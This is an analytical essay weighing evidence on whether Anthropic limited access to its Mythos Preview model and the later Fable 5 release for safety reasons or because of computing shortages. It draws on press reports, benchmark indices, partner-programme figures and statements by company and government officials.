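Sceptics reasonably objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview on several tests, and that OpenAI had released it to the public in April without a disaster. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes part of the confusion to some comparisons having used the weaker of Mythos Preview's two versions. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which placed the partners' version about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

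Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a flaw. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked networking tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

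This makes some of the publicity look exaggerated, but it hardly weakens the case for restricting the model. Defenders benefit from a long list of flaws, but an attacker needs a working exploit for only one, and Mythos Preview had improved most at writing exploits. The danger was real enough to explain the decision, though Anthropic might not have had the chips to release even a harmless model of the same size.

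OpenAI's behaviour that month also supports the safety explanation. The Financial Times notes that OpenAI limited a similar model to selected customers around the time it was telling investors about its large advantage in computing. By the earlier test of what rivals do, this makes a chip shortage a less likely reason for either company's restrictions. However, OpenAI may have been copying a successful piece of marketing, and its public release of GPT-5.5 soon afterwards showed that it was willing to offer strong hacking skills widely if classifiers guarded them.

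### The White House objects

At the end of April the dispute shifted from public access to partner access. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the first 50. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected because officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, whose National Security Agency was already using it.

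The fear of misuse had some basis, because a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Quartz reports that Anthropic investigated and found that the breach was confined to an outside vendor's systems. More partners would mean more vendors, and so more places where such a breach could happen.

The worry about computing is harder to assess. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. OpenAI had made the same claim in its memo, which the press had covered three weeks earlier. The officials may have had better information, perhaps from the NSA's own experience of the service, but nobody has published any. Sacks was also a longstanding critic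 of Anthropic.

Given the objection, concerns about capacity could have delayed the partners even if Anthropic had plenty of chips for them, because officials only had to believe there was a shortage. In that case, a new data centre might have sped up the expansion by reassuring the government, although it would not have addressed the worry about misuse.

### What Anthropic denied

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson responding directly to the report as saying "Compute is not a constraint". In the same sentence, the company said it was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in". The question was about 70 more organisations, so the statement most naturally means that Anthropic had enough chips for them. Axios left out words from the middle of the sentence that might have clarified what the claim covered.

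Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, also denied in May that computing had been a factor. Anthropic's staff described the decision at issue as the limited release to defenders. Dario Amodei's denial seems to have been broader. PulseAugur's *Jamie Dimon backs trillion-dollar AI boom, discusses Anthropic's Mythos risks* reports that Amodei, at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase, attributed the limited release to something other than computing constraints. But that page is an AI-written summary and could easily have dropped a qualification. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes the company's position as broader still, with safety as the only motive.

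There are three ways to understand these denials, and they make very different claims.

| What Anthropic may have meant | How believable it is |
|---|---|
| It had enough chips to serve more partners | Very, since the number of partners was small |
| A shortage was not the reason it withheld the model from the public | Fairly, since it also lacked the safeguards it wanted |
| It had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model | Hardly, given the outages and what happened in June |

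None of the quoted statements clearly makes the last claim. A company can decide against a release on safety grounds without ever finding out whether it had enough chips for one. In that case, Amodei could have been right about the reason for the decision, and Thompson could also have been right that a general release would have overwhelmed the servers.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, since its business customers need a reliable service. But when it announced the SpaceX deal on 6 May, a week after the denial, it wrote that the new chips would directly improve capacity for its Pro and Max subscribers. Its openness about limited capacity for subscribers makes its denial about partners somewhat more credible.

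### What changed in May and June

The SpaceX deal looks like a natural experiment. Anthropic got more chips and raised the limits on its ordinary models the same day, but kept Mythos Preview closed to the public. If capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic might have used some of the new chips for Mythos Preview.

The experiment is weak evidence because the deal was small compared with what a Mythos release would need. Colossus 1 supplies a little over 300 megawatts, about a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI thought Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By the earlier calculation, a fifth more computing would let only about 5% of Opus use move to Mythos Preview, even if demand didn't otherwise grow. Anthropic's existing subscribers were also complaining about their limits. A company that badly wanted to release Mythos but lacked the chips might have used the new ones in the same way.

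The June release is also hard to interpret. On 9 June Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, available to the public with the classifiers described earlier. This met the condition it had published in April, that safeguards improve. Fable 5 was also priced 60% lower per token than Mythos Preview. If the lower price reflected lower running costs, Anthropic had met the condition in the leaked draft too.

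The price may exaggerate the gain in efficiency. Anthropic may have charged the first partners a high margin, knowing that many were rich companies with free credits, then lowered it to win a larger market. But efficiency probably did improve somewhat, since the company had been working on it since at least March. Fable 5 also came with a classifier against distillation, which addressed the other commercial motive Thompson had suggested. Safeguards, chips, price and protection from copying all changed between April and June, so the release date alone cannot show which of them mattered.

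Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) seems to complicate the safety explanation. In that post, published on 2 June, the company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later, it launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough.

Anthropic can't have built and tested the safeguards in a week. It may have meant that it had no safeguards that were both strong and precise. The post describes that combination as a major challenge, and Fable 5 launched with deliberately broad classifiers. Alternatively, Anthropic may have written the post before the last test results came in, or been careless. Whichever is right, the requirement was partly a matter of judgement.

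Thompson took up this point in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, after the government forced Fable 5 offline. He asks why Anthropic released the model at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and finds much of the answer in economics. The safeguards are a fair answer to his question, because Anthropic did not release the unprotected model to the public, but they do less to explain why it was in such a hurry. With costs growing fast and rivals close behind, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to wait.

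### Why so few partners?

Limited computing capacity is a poor explanation for the size of the partner programme. At the full rate for Colossus 1, $1.25 billion a month, the partners' $100 million in credits would pay for about two and a half days of its use. If Mythos Preview's price at least covered the cost of running it, spending all the credits would have used no more computing than that. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's whole fleet was more than four times as large as Colossus 1, so the credits amounted to roughly half a day of Anthropic's total capacity, spread over weeks or months. If 120 partners had spent at the same rate, the total would still have been only a little over a day.

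The estimate could be several times too low, since partners may also have spent their own money and the model may have cost more to run than Anthropic charged, but the true figure would still be small. Anthropic's other choices also fit badly with rationing. It gave computing away, and it reported in June that every partner had begun using the model "at large scale" within weeks. It selected organisations by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

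Safety was therefore very probably the main reason Anthropic started with about 50 partners (moderate to high confidence). The work each partner created may also have kept the number down. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and fixing them as the new bottleneck. A shortage of people who could fix software would slow such a programme even if chips were plentiful.

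From late April, government objections were probably the main limit on adding more organisations. Anthropic was ready to admit about 70, but officials objected. On 2 June the company announced about 150, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with officials and others. It seems to have spent most of those five weeks waiting for agreement (moderate confidence). New partners still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, so the company might have spent part of that time checking them even if officials had not objected.

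It is less certain why the officials changed their minds. The SpaceX deal came about a week after their objection and could have eased their worry about computing. The eventual expansion was also twice as large as the one they had opposed. But Anthropic may have satisfied them on security instead. Capacity may therefore have affected the partners indirectly, though no public evidence shows how much.

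### Why not everyone?

For a general release, the but-for test has to be run in both directions. If Anthropic had owned plenty of idle chips in April, that alone would probably not have brought a general release that month (moderate to high confidence). Anthropic would still have had a model that could write exploits for major browsers, and no safeguards it trusted to stop strangers from using it that way. It had announced a plan to test such safeguards on an Opus model first. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, but by June Anthropic was comparing Fable 5's protection with that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The lack of trusted safeguards therefore looks like a real obstacle that Anthropic was working to remove.

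If the safeguards had been ready in April but the chips had not, Anthropic could still have opened the API, where a high price would have held demand down. But even in June, when it had the first of the SpaceX chips and a model at less than half the price of April's, it planned to take Fable 5 off subscription plans after two weeks. In April it had fewer chips and a more expensive model, so it could have offered subscribers a short trial or a very small allowance at best (moderate confidence).

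Safety was therefore the binding constraint for API customers, who pay by use. For subscribers that spring, safety and capacity were close to being joint constraints, because lasting access on a normal plan needed both. Ball's answer of "both" is right about subscribers, but much less so about API customers and hardly at all about the first partners. Brundage's doubts hold up well for the last two groups.

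The evidence does not show why the release came in June rather than May or July. The classifiers may have been the last part Anthropic finished, or they may have been good enough for some weeks while engineers reduced the compute needed to run the model. An internal forecast of demand for Mythos Preview, or the date when the classifiers first passed their tests, would help answer this. Without either, it is somewhat more likely that safety determined the date than capacity did, because Anthropic opened the API to everyone at once but still had to ration subscribers' use (low confidence).
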